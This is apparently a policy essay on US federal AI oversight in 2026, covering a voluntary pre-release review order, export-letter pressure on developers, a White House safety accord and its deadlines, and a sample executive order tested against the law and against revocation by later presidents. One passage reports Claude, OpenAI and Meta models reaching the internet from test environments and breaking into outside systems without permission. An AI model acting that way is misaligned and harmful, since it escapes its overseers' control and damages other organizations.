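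State laws already bind frontier developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to write and publish safety protocols. A leaked draft of Trump's order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, but the final version omitted both passages. Bullock still thought the administration would probably target the law. He considered the law a light burden because every frontier developer already published such protocols.

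Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state laws, except those on child safety. He evidently accepted that only Congress could override state laws directly.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began work on a way to examine such models before release. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on May 21. It called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

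*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had recently been Trump's AI adviser, telephoned the president that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary review could harden into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favored signing, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had just urged the president to make testing mandatory.

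Trump signed a revised version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in the draft. One critic of the longer window had pointed out that reviews could pile up, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

Most of the order concerns the government's own computer networks. Under Section 3, officials had 60 days to design a review process for developers.

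1. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, using a classified benchmark. Its director sets a threshold, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model."

2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.

3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The period comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners," not before the public release, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

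4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Hospitals, banks or utilities, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get it.

A developer can refuse to take part at any stage. Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He cited no statute as his authority and did not need one, because he was instructing only his own officials.

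In 2023, Biden required developers to file reports and published the threshold that triggered them. Under the June 2026 order, developers have no obligations to the government and have to ask what the threshold is. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other gaps: major developers might decline to participate, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and agencies had to do the work with existing funds. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Olaizola Rosenblat thought Trump had created a useful basis for regulation but should have made the process mandatory.

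After the signing was cancelled, Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft as about the mildest response the government could make to a serious risk. They thought the alternative was government access through back channels, on terms officials would set case by case. Rozenshtein, who also analyzed the Pentagon's and the Commerce Department's powers over Anthropic, later took a job at the company.

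### Whether voluntary review became licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the export-control letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline. Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this "at their request." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

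The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amounted to a licensing system without a statute. Officials were deciding which standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could use it. The administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary review in early August but did not publish it. The think tank warned that a president could use such a system to favor a company he had invested in, or to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

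It also described the export letter as starkly contradicting Trump's promise not to create a licensing requirement. But Trump wrote in the order only that "this section" does not authorize mandatory licensing, and elsewhere that the order does not reduce any agency's legal authority. Commerce relied on export law, so it did not break the order's terms, although developers had good reason to feel misled.

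One can also reasonably argue that OpenAI made its own choice. Releasing a product without a required license is illegal, but OpenAI would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, unless Commerce had first sent it a letter too. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let government researchers test their major models before release long before anyone threatened them with export controls. A developer may want the government's help in finding dangerous flaws, or simply its goodwill.

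Those earlier agreements were about testing, though, and in June OpenAI postponed a public launch it wanted to go ahead with. A competitor had just lost two models overnight, and a similar letter could cut off OpenAI's own foreign customers. Jeffrey Kessler made that threat more explicit in July, when he mentioned his export bureau's "tools" to Congress.

The threat probably made refusal unattractive. Still, OpenAI's 12-day delay of one launch is weak evidence of a licensing system, and nobody outside the government knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

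An informal request is worse for a developer than a licensing requirement in that it is harder to challenge. A company that is refused a license can normally challenge the decision, and there are rules to judge it against. OpenAI had received no order that a judge could review.

### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

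Trump and the heads of six companies responded on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed, though Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the White House lunch that day.

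The text fits on one page, with a second for signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
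- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The first layer applies during training, which neither GSA's contract clause nor the export letter could govern directly. So on paper, the accord covers more of what worries safety researchers than any of the binding measures. But each company decides which controls are adequate, and the accord does not specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release.

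Trump called the accord "morally binding." When asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

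### The task force and its deadlines

Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's exclusion.

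The accord had set no dates. The task force met the six companies on December 3, and they agreed on several dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
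| Internal team | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

These are mostly deadlines for starting work. A company can meet the December date by hiring an auditor, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording on boards is even weaker, since each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

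The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to bring a deception case against a developer that announced an audit it had never commissioned, but a developer that hired its auditor late would break no law. A company might still meet the deadlines to avoid bad publicity, to reassure customers and investors, or because of what happened to Anthropic in June.

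The Fahy Committee could not give orders either, but it could read the Army's personnel files, question its officers and take a dispute to the president, who commanded the Army. The accord gives the task force no comparable access to a developer's records. The auditors report to the developer's board.

### Who wants a statute

In November 2026, Amodei published the most detailed proposal from a developer, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

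The waiting period and the power to block training would be hard to create by executive order, because they concern what a company does on its own computers before it sells or exports anything.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic can afford audits more easily than a start-up. After its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, it also has a direct interest in replacing officials' discretion with fixed procedures. But the waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

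Other executives besides Amodei are asking for rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington. According to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026), OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks involving Cruz.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii argued against relying on AI companies' promises. Some of the companies were preparing to go public, in what could be the largest such offerings ever, and he doubted that they would put safety ahead of their share price at that moment. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants national security to be the basis for making testing before release mandatory. He was glad the administration was already doing some informal testing, but wanted a process that would guarantee it continued.

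The Center for American Progress wants a statute for a different reason. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and thinks Congress should grant a temporary power to do so. In return, the government would have to disclose its actions, companies could challenge them in court, and Congress might be able to overrule them.

Trump opposes new restrictions. In September he dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He added that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks developers can regulate themselves and fears that a moratorium would let China take the lead. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance also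 prefers working with the companies to regulating them.

Some legislators take intermediate positions. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's description of the risks as a hoax, but wanted the industry to write its own standards first and Congress to put some of them into law later. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposes overriding state laws with a weak one. Even people who want a bill may therefore hold it up because they disagree about state laws.

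Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the November midterm elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not to uniform state laws. Trump could veto a bill that made either change until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

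## A sample order for AI developers, tested against the law and a change of president

People who admire the 1948 order often draw a general lesson from it. W&M Magazine (2025), published by the university William & Mary, cites it as a change that would have been "difficult, if not impossible, through the legislative process." The historian Douglas Brinkley made a similar point in a lecture, according to Rice University's *‘Executive order mania’*. Both were discussing executive orders in general. Applied to AI, the argument in its strongest form has four premises:

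1. Congress was stuck. In 1948 it would not decide how the armed forces should treat Black servicemen, and today it cannot agree on a bill for frontier developers.
2. Truman already had the power he needed, so he could act without a new statute.
3. The order bound the people it addressed, including generals who disagreed with it.
4. The change lasted after Truman left office, under presidents of both parties.

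Therefore, a president who faces a deadlocked Congress can make a binding and lasting rule by executive order, and could make one for AI.

The first premise is broadly right, although Truman never asked Congress to integrate the forces. Whether the second and third carry over to AI depends on what the order requires and of whom. Consider an invented order with four clauses:

1. Federal agencies may use an AI model only if it has passed a safety test set by the Commerce Department.
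2. A frontier developer that sells to the government must hire an outside auditor to examine its safety practices.
3. Every developer that trains a model above a computing threshold must report the training run to the Commerce Department.
4. No developer may release a frontier model until the Commerce Department has approved it.

### Who would have to obey, and on what authority

Clause 1 is closest to what Truman did. It binds federal employees and soldiers, whom the President can instruct, and Congress has already told OMB to guide agencies' use of AI. A developer whose model failed the test would have weak grounds to sue, since no company has a right to government business. Its best chance would be to show that officials had designed the test to punish it. Evidence of that kind helped Anthropic win in California. If agencies wrote the test into their purchasing terms, a developer could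 also demand the public comment period that federal law requires for many such rules.

A developer can avoid clause 1 by not selling to the government, or by building a government edition that passes while leaving the public version unchanged. Agencies could also evade it through waivers. An office that relied on a model that failed would ask for one, and OMB's present rules let the agency's own chief AI officer grant it. Truman had the Fahy Committee to look for evasions, and clause 1 would need a similar body.

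Clause 2 applies to private companies through their government contracts. *Swept Away* (Rudalevige, 2026), a study of Trump's second-term orders, describes such contract conditions as common presidential practice. The President would cite the Procurement Act, and most courts would judge the clause by how closely the audits served economy and efficiency in purchasing.

Clause 2 covers all of a company's safety practices, including those for models it never sells to the government. If the clause covered only the model an agency was buying, the government could defend it as quality control. The D.C. Circuit might accept the clause as written, but the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, probably would not, because it requires a specific provision of the act to support each rule.

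The President could improve the order's odds by publishing an estimate of what the audits would cost and save, since the Labor Department hurt its wage rule by not quantifying the savings. The added cost should be modest for the six companies that signed the accord, because they have already agreed to hire auditors by December 31.

A developer that objected to the clause could give up its federal sales, which are a small part of the largest companies' revenue, or leave them to a cloud company that resells its model. It could also hire a lenient auditor, unless the clause set standards for auditors and required them to send their findings to the government.

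Clause 3 applies whether or not a developer has a federal contract, so it must rest on a statute. Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to impose a similar duty in 2023, and no court ruled on whether he could. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that Biden had stretched the act "beyond its textual and historical purposes," because disclosures have little to do with boosting production, stockpiling or buying goods.

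That objection is weaker against clause 3 than against Biden's order, because clause 3 covers only information about training runs, not safety test results. A more immediate problem is that most of the act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

A developer might avoid clause 3 by dividing up its training. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations. A company uses 9 × 10^25 for a model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 for a later round of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Neither run crosses the threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The clause should therefore count all the computation that goes into a model, including the computation used to train any earlier model the company built it from. Even then, better training methods would let some developers stay just under the threshold.

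Clause 4 would restrict developers the most and has the weakest legal basis. No statute gives the executive branch a general power to license AI models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) found the same problem with Trump's attempt to displace state AI laws, because the Constitution does not give the President that power and Congress has not delegated it.

A president could try to combine authority for the order from export law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act, but none of them clearly covers the release of an AI model to Americans.

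Without a statute, the President would have to rely on the Constitution alone, as Truman did when he lost the steel seizure case. The government's lawyers could argue that Congress has never rejected licensing, which would put clause 4 in Justice Jackson's middle category. They would still have to identify an independent presidential power over private software companies.

A developer could defy clause 4 by releasing its model without approval. An executive order cannot create a crime by itself, so prosecutors would have to find a statute that the release violated. A more cautious developer could sue before releasing its model, or use its strongest model only internally, which is not a release. Some would probably wait for approval anyway, because officials have other ways to hurt developers. OpenAI held back a public launch in June 2026 after an informal request.

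| Clause | Who must obey | Power | Best challenge | How a developer could avoid it | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tested models only | Federal agencies | Control of the executive branch; AI in Government Act | Officials designed the test to punish one company | Don't sell to agencies, or sell them a special edition | Strong |
| 2. Outside auditor | Developers with federal contracts | Procurement Act | Audits of models the government never buys don't serve purchasing | Give up federal sales, use a reseller or pick a lenient auditor | Good if limited to purchased models; otherwise uncertain |
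| 3. Reports on training | All developers above the threshold | Defense Production Act, section 705 | The act is about supply, not oversight of AI | Split up training or stay under the threshold | Uncertain |
| 4. Approval before release | All frontier developers | No clear source | Only Congress can impose this duty | Release and defend the case, or use the model only internally | Poor |

The second and third premises hold without much qualification only for clause 1. A president who wanted all four clauses would do better to issue them in separate orders, so that a ruling against clause 4 would be less likely to delay the others.

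### How long executive orders last

Even if the courts upheld every clause, the next president could revoke the order on the first day in office. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change earlier orders, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group. *Executive Action that Lasts*, by Lowande and Poznansky, covers a longer period, from 1937 to early 2021, and counts about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 orders, or about a quarter.

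Neither figure gives the odds that an AI order would survive. Many revocations are housekeeping. In 1986, Ronald Reagan canceled more than 360 orders with a single order, and the White House called them all "obsolete or inactive." That one order accounted for about 23 percent of the revocations in an earlier dataset. But most orders that survive are routine, and later presidents have little reason to cancel them. An order on a disputed subject is probably more likely to be canceled than the average order.

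In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower tested what makes an order last. Foster, in *Persistent unilateral action* (2024), lists the main factors Thrower identified: how closely the current president agrees with the one who issued the order, how strong the order's statutory authority is, what political costs the issuing president faced, and whether that president and Congress were aligned.

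Thrower found that orders issued when the other party controlled Congress tended to last longer. One explanation is that presidents moderate such orders to avoid provoking Congress. Her paper *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* also suggests that conflict between the branches produces better orders with wider agreement. Truman's order fits the pattern, since Republicans controlled Congress in 1948 and his aides worded it to limit offense.

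The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in Thrower's data, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president, and reran the analysis. Most of the results could be positive, negative or insignificant depending on the choice of control variables. The result for disagreement between the issuing president and a later one was the most robust.

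They then used a simpler method, checking whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The average chance of revocation was 11 percent. It rose by about 4.5 percentage points when the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points when the original president's party had controlled Congress.

An earlier count found that a change of party had almost no effect on reversals. According to Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders*, James Pfiffner and Josh Lee of George Mason University found that reversals averaged 7.8 percent a year after a change of party and 7.1 percent without one. The article suggests this may be because most orders are routine. Averages that include so many uncontroversial orders could easily hide a larger effect on the few that divide the parties.

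Pfiffner and Lee also counted the orders that new presidents reversed in their first 30 days. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) reported that nine presidents had reversed three or fewer and that Barack Obama had reversed the most, with eight. On January 20, 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Rudalevige's count, and he soon rescinded more than 100 directives from the previous six decades. The totals are not strictly comparable, because Rudalevige included memoranda. Even so, studies whose data end in 2013 or early 2021 probably make an order signed today look safer than it is.

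A president who wants to revoke an order also has to consider Congress and the public. *Between Two Fires* found that presidents altered fewer orders when they faced an opposing or united Congress and when public disapproval was high. The effect was strongest for revocations and for orders far from the president's own views. Broad public support for an AI rule might therefore protect it from a hostile successor, especially if that successor is unpopular.

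### Transgender military service, 2016 to 2026

Presidents have repeatedly used the command power behind Truman's order to change the policy on transgender troops. Before 2016 the Defense Department treated transgender conditions as grounds for rejecting recruits and discharging serving members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transgender Servicemembers*. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter allowed transgender troops to serve openly from June 30, 2016.

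On July 26, 2017, the 69th anniversary of Truman's order, Trump announced on Twitter that he planned to reverse Carter's policy. He signed a memorandum a month later, but federal judges blocked it with four injunctions. Carter's successor, James Mattis, asked a panel to study the effect of transgender troops on "military readiness and lethality," as Ryan (2025) recounts in *Moving Forward*. In 2018 Trump replaced his first memorandum so that Mattis could adopt a revised policy. The Supreme Court let its restrictions proceed in January 2019, and they took effect that April.

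Biden reversed them by executive order in January 2021. He wrote that Carter's conclusions "remain valid" and noted that the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had testified in 2018 that they knew of no problems with unit cohesion.

Trump restored a ban on January 27, 2025, with Executive Order 14183, *Prioritizing Military Excellence and Readiness* (2025). He cited the Constitution, the laws of the United States and his position as Commander in Chief, almost exactly as Truman had. This was the armed forces' fourth policy in less than nine years.

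Lawsuits over the latest ban continue. Judge Ana Reyes blocked it in March 2025, but the Supreme Court, in a different case, let the Pentagon enforce it during the litigation. On June 1, 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit panel found that the administration had imposed the ban unlawfully. The judges protected current service members who had sued but let the Pentagon keep turning away transgender recruits.

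On November 17 the same panel refused, 2–1, to delay its ruling while the government went to the Supreme Court. ABC News' *Divided appeals court blocks Pentagon from expelling several transgender troops* (2026) reported that 27 people were covered, according to their lawyers. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, thought courts had no power to second-guess the military's decision. Reyes has since certified the case as a class action for transgender people in the military (Tammye, *Judge certifies trans service members' lawsuit as class action case*, 2026). That could allow later rulings to protect many more people.

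Truman's policy had advantages that Carter's and Biden's lacked. Black soldiers made up almost a tenth of the Army in 1948, and the Army came to depend on them as replacements in Korea. Estimates from 2014 and 2016 put the number of transgender people in the active and reserve forces at between about 4,000 and 15,500, so the services could exclude them without a comparable loss of manpower. The services also continued integrating under Eisenhower after the presidency changed parties in 1953. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on Washington's schools then helped protect Truman's policy, but the Court has not settled whether excluding transgender troops is constitutional.

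Clause 1 is the safest part of the sample order in court, but this history suggests it could be short-lived. A president has broad power to tell agencies which models to use, and the next president can use the same power to change those instructions. Trump replaced Biden's main instructions on agencies' use of AI about a year after they were issued.

### What makes a rule harder to undo

An agency normally has to go through a public process to repeal a formal rule, so clause 3 would be safer as a formal rule than as an instruction in an order. If the administration started the rulemaking now, it would have about two years to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029.

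The protection is incomplete. Rudalevige notes that Trump declared some regulations no longer in effect without following the required process. Someone would have to sue to restore them, and a developer relieved of a reporting duty would have no reason to sue.

A contract clause can remain in force after a president revokes the order behind it, until the parties change it or the contract ends. That gives the government some protection against a developer that wants to back out. But the clause does little if the government no longer wants to enforce it, as happened with contractors' affirmative action promises in January 2025.

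**Changed institutions.** Some orders have effects that a later president cannot easily reverse. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles, from local police. The police returned it, and the Pentagon scrapped much of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but in practice this did not change what police received. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had revoked 21 percent of orders that released, moved or set aside government property or personnel, compared with 30 percent of other orders.

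Under their classification, an order that states a policy and creates an advisory committee, as Truman's did, would probably count as easy to reverse. His policy became hard to undo because the Army later dissolved its Black units and assigned their soldiers throughout the force. The sample order would likewise depend on lasting changes inside companies. A developer that had rebuilt its systems to protect model weights would have little reason to remove the protection, but it could easily dismiss an auditor or shrink a safety team.

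Foster argues that an order is also more likely to last if it strengthens groups that will defend it. He contrasts two policies. Republican presidents since Reagan have barred foreign aid to groups that provide or promote abortion, and Democratic presidents have lifted the ban each time. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that were legal under state law. The industry grew and had become harder to suppress by the time Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the instructions in January 2018. Two years later, federal enforcement had still not visibly resumed.

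Clause 2 could create a similar constituency, since auditing firms would earn money from the rule and some customers might come to rely on the audits. Clause 3 would mostly produce information for officials, so few people outside the government would have a reason to fight for it. Developers that disliked either clause would have far more money for lobbying than the auditors.

**Enactment by Congress.** A statute offers the best protection because a president cannot repeal it alone. Congress could write a duty to report large training runs into the next renewal of the Defense Production Act, which would remove most of the doubt about clause 3. It could also give the office that runs the tests in clause 1 its own legal mandate and budget. Neither step would require a comprehensive AI bill.

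A president can still decline to enforce a statute. Congress passed a ban on TikTok by wide margins and the Supreme Court upheld it, but in 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it, as Rudalevige points out.
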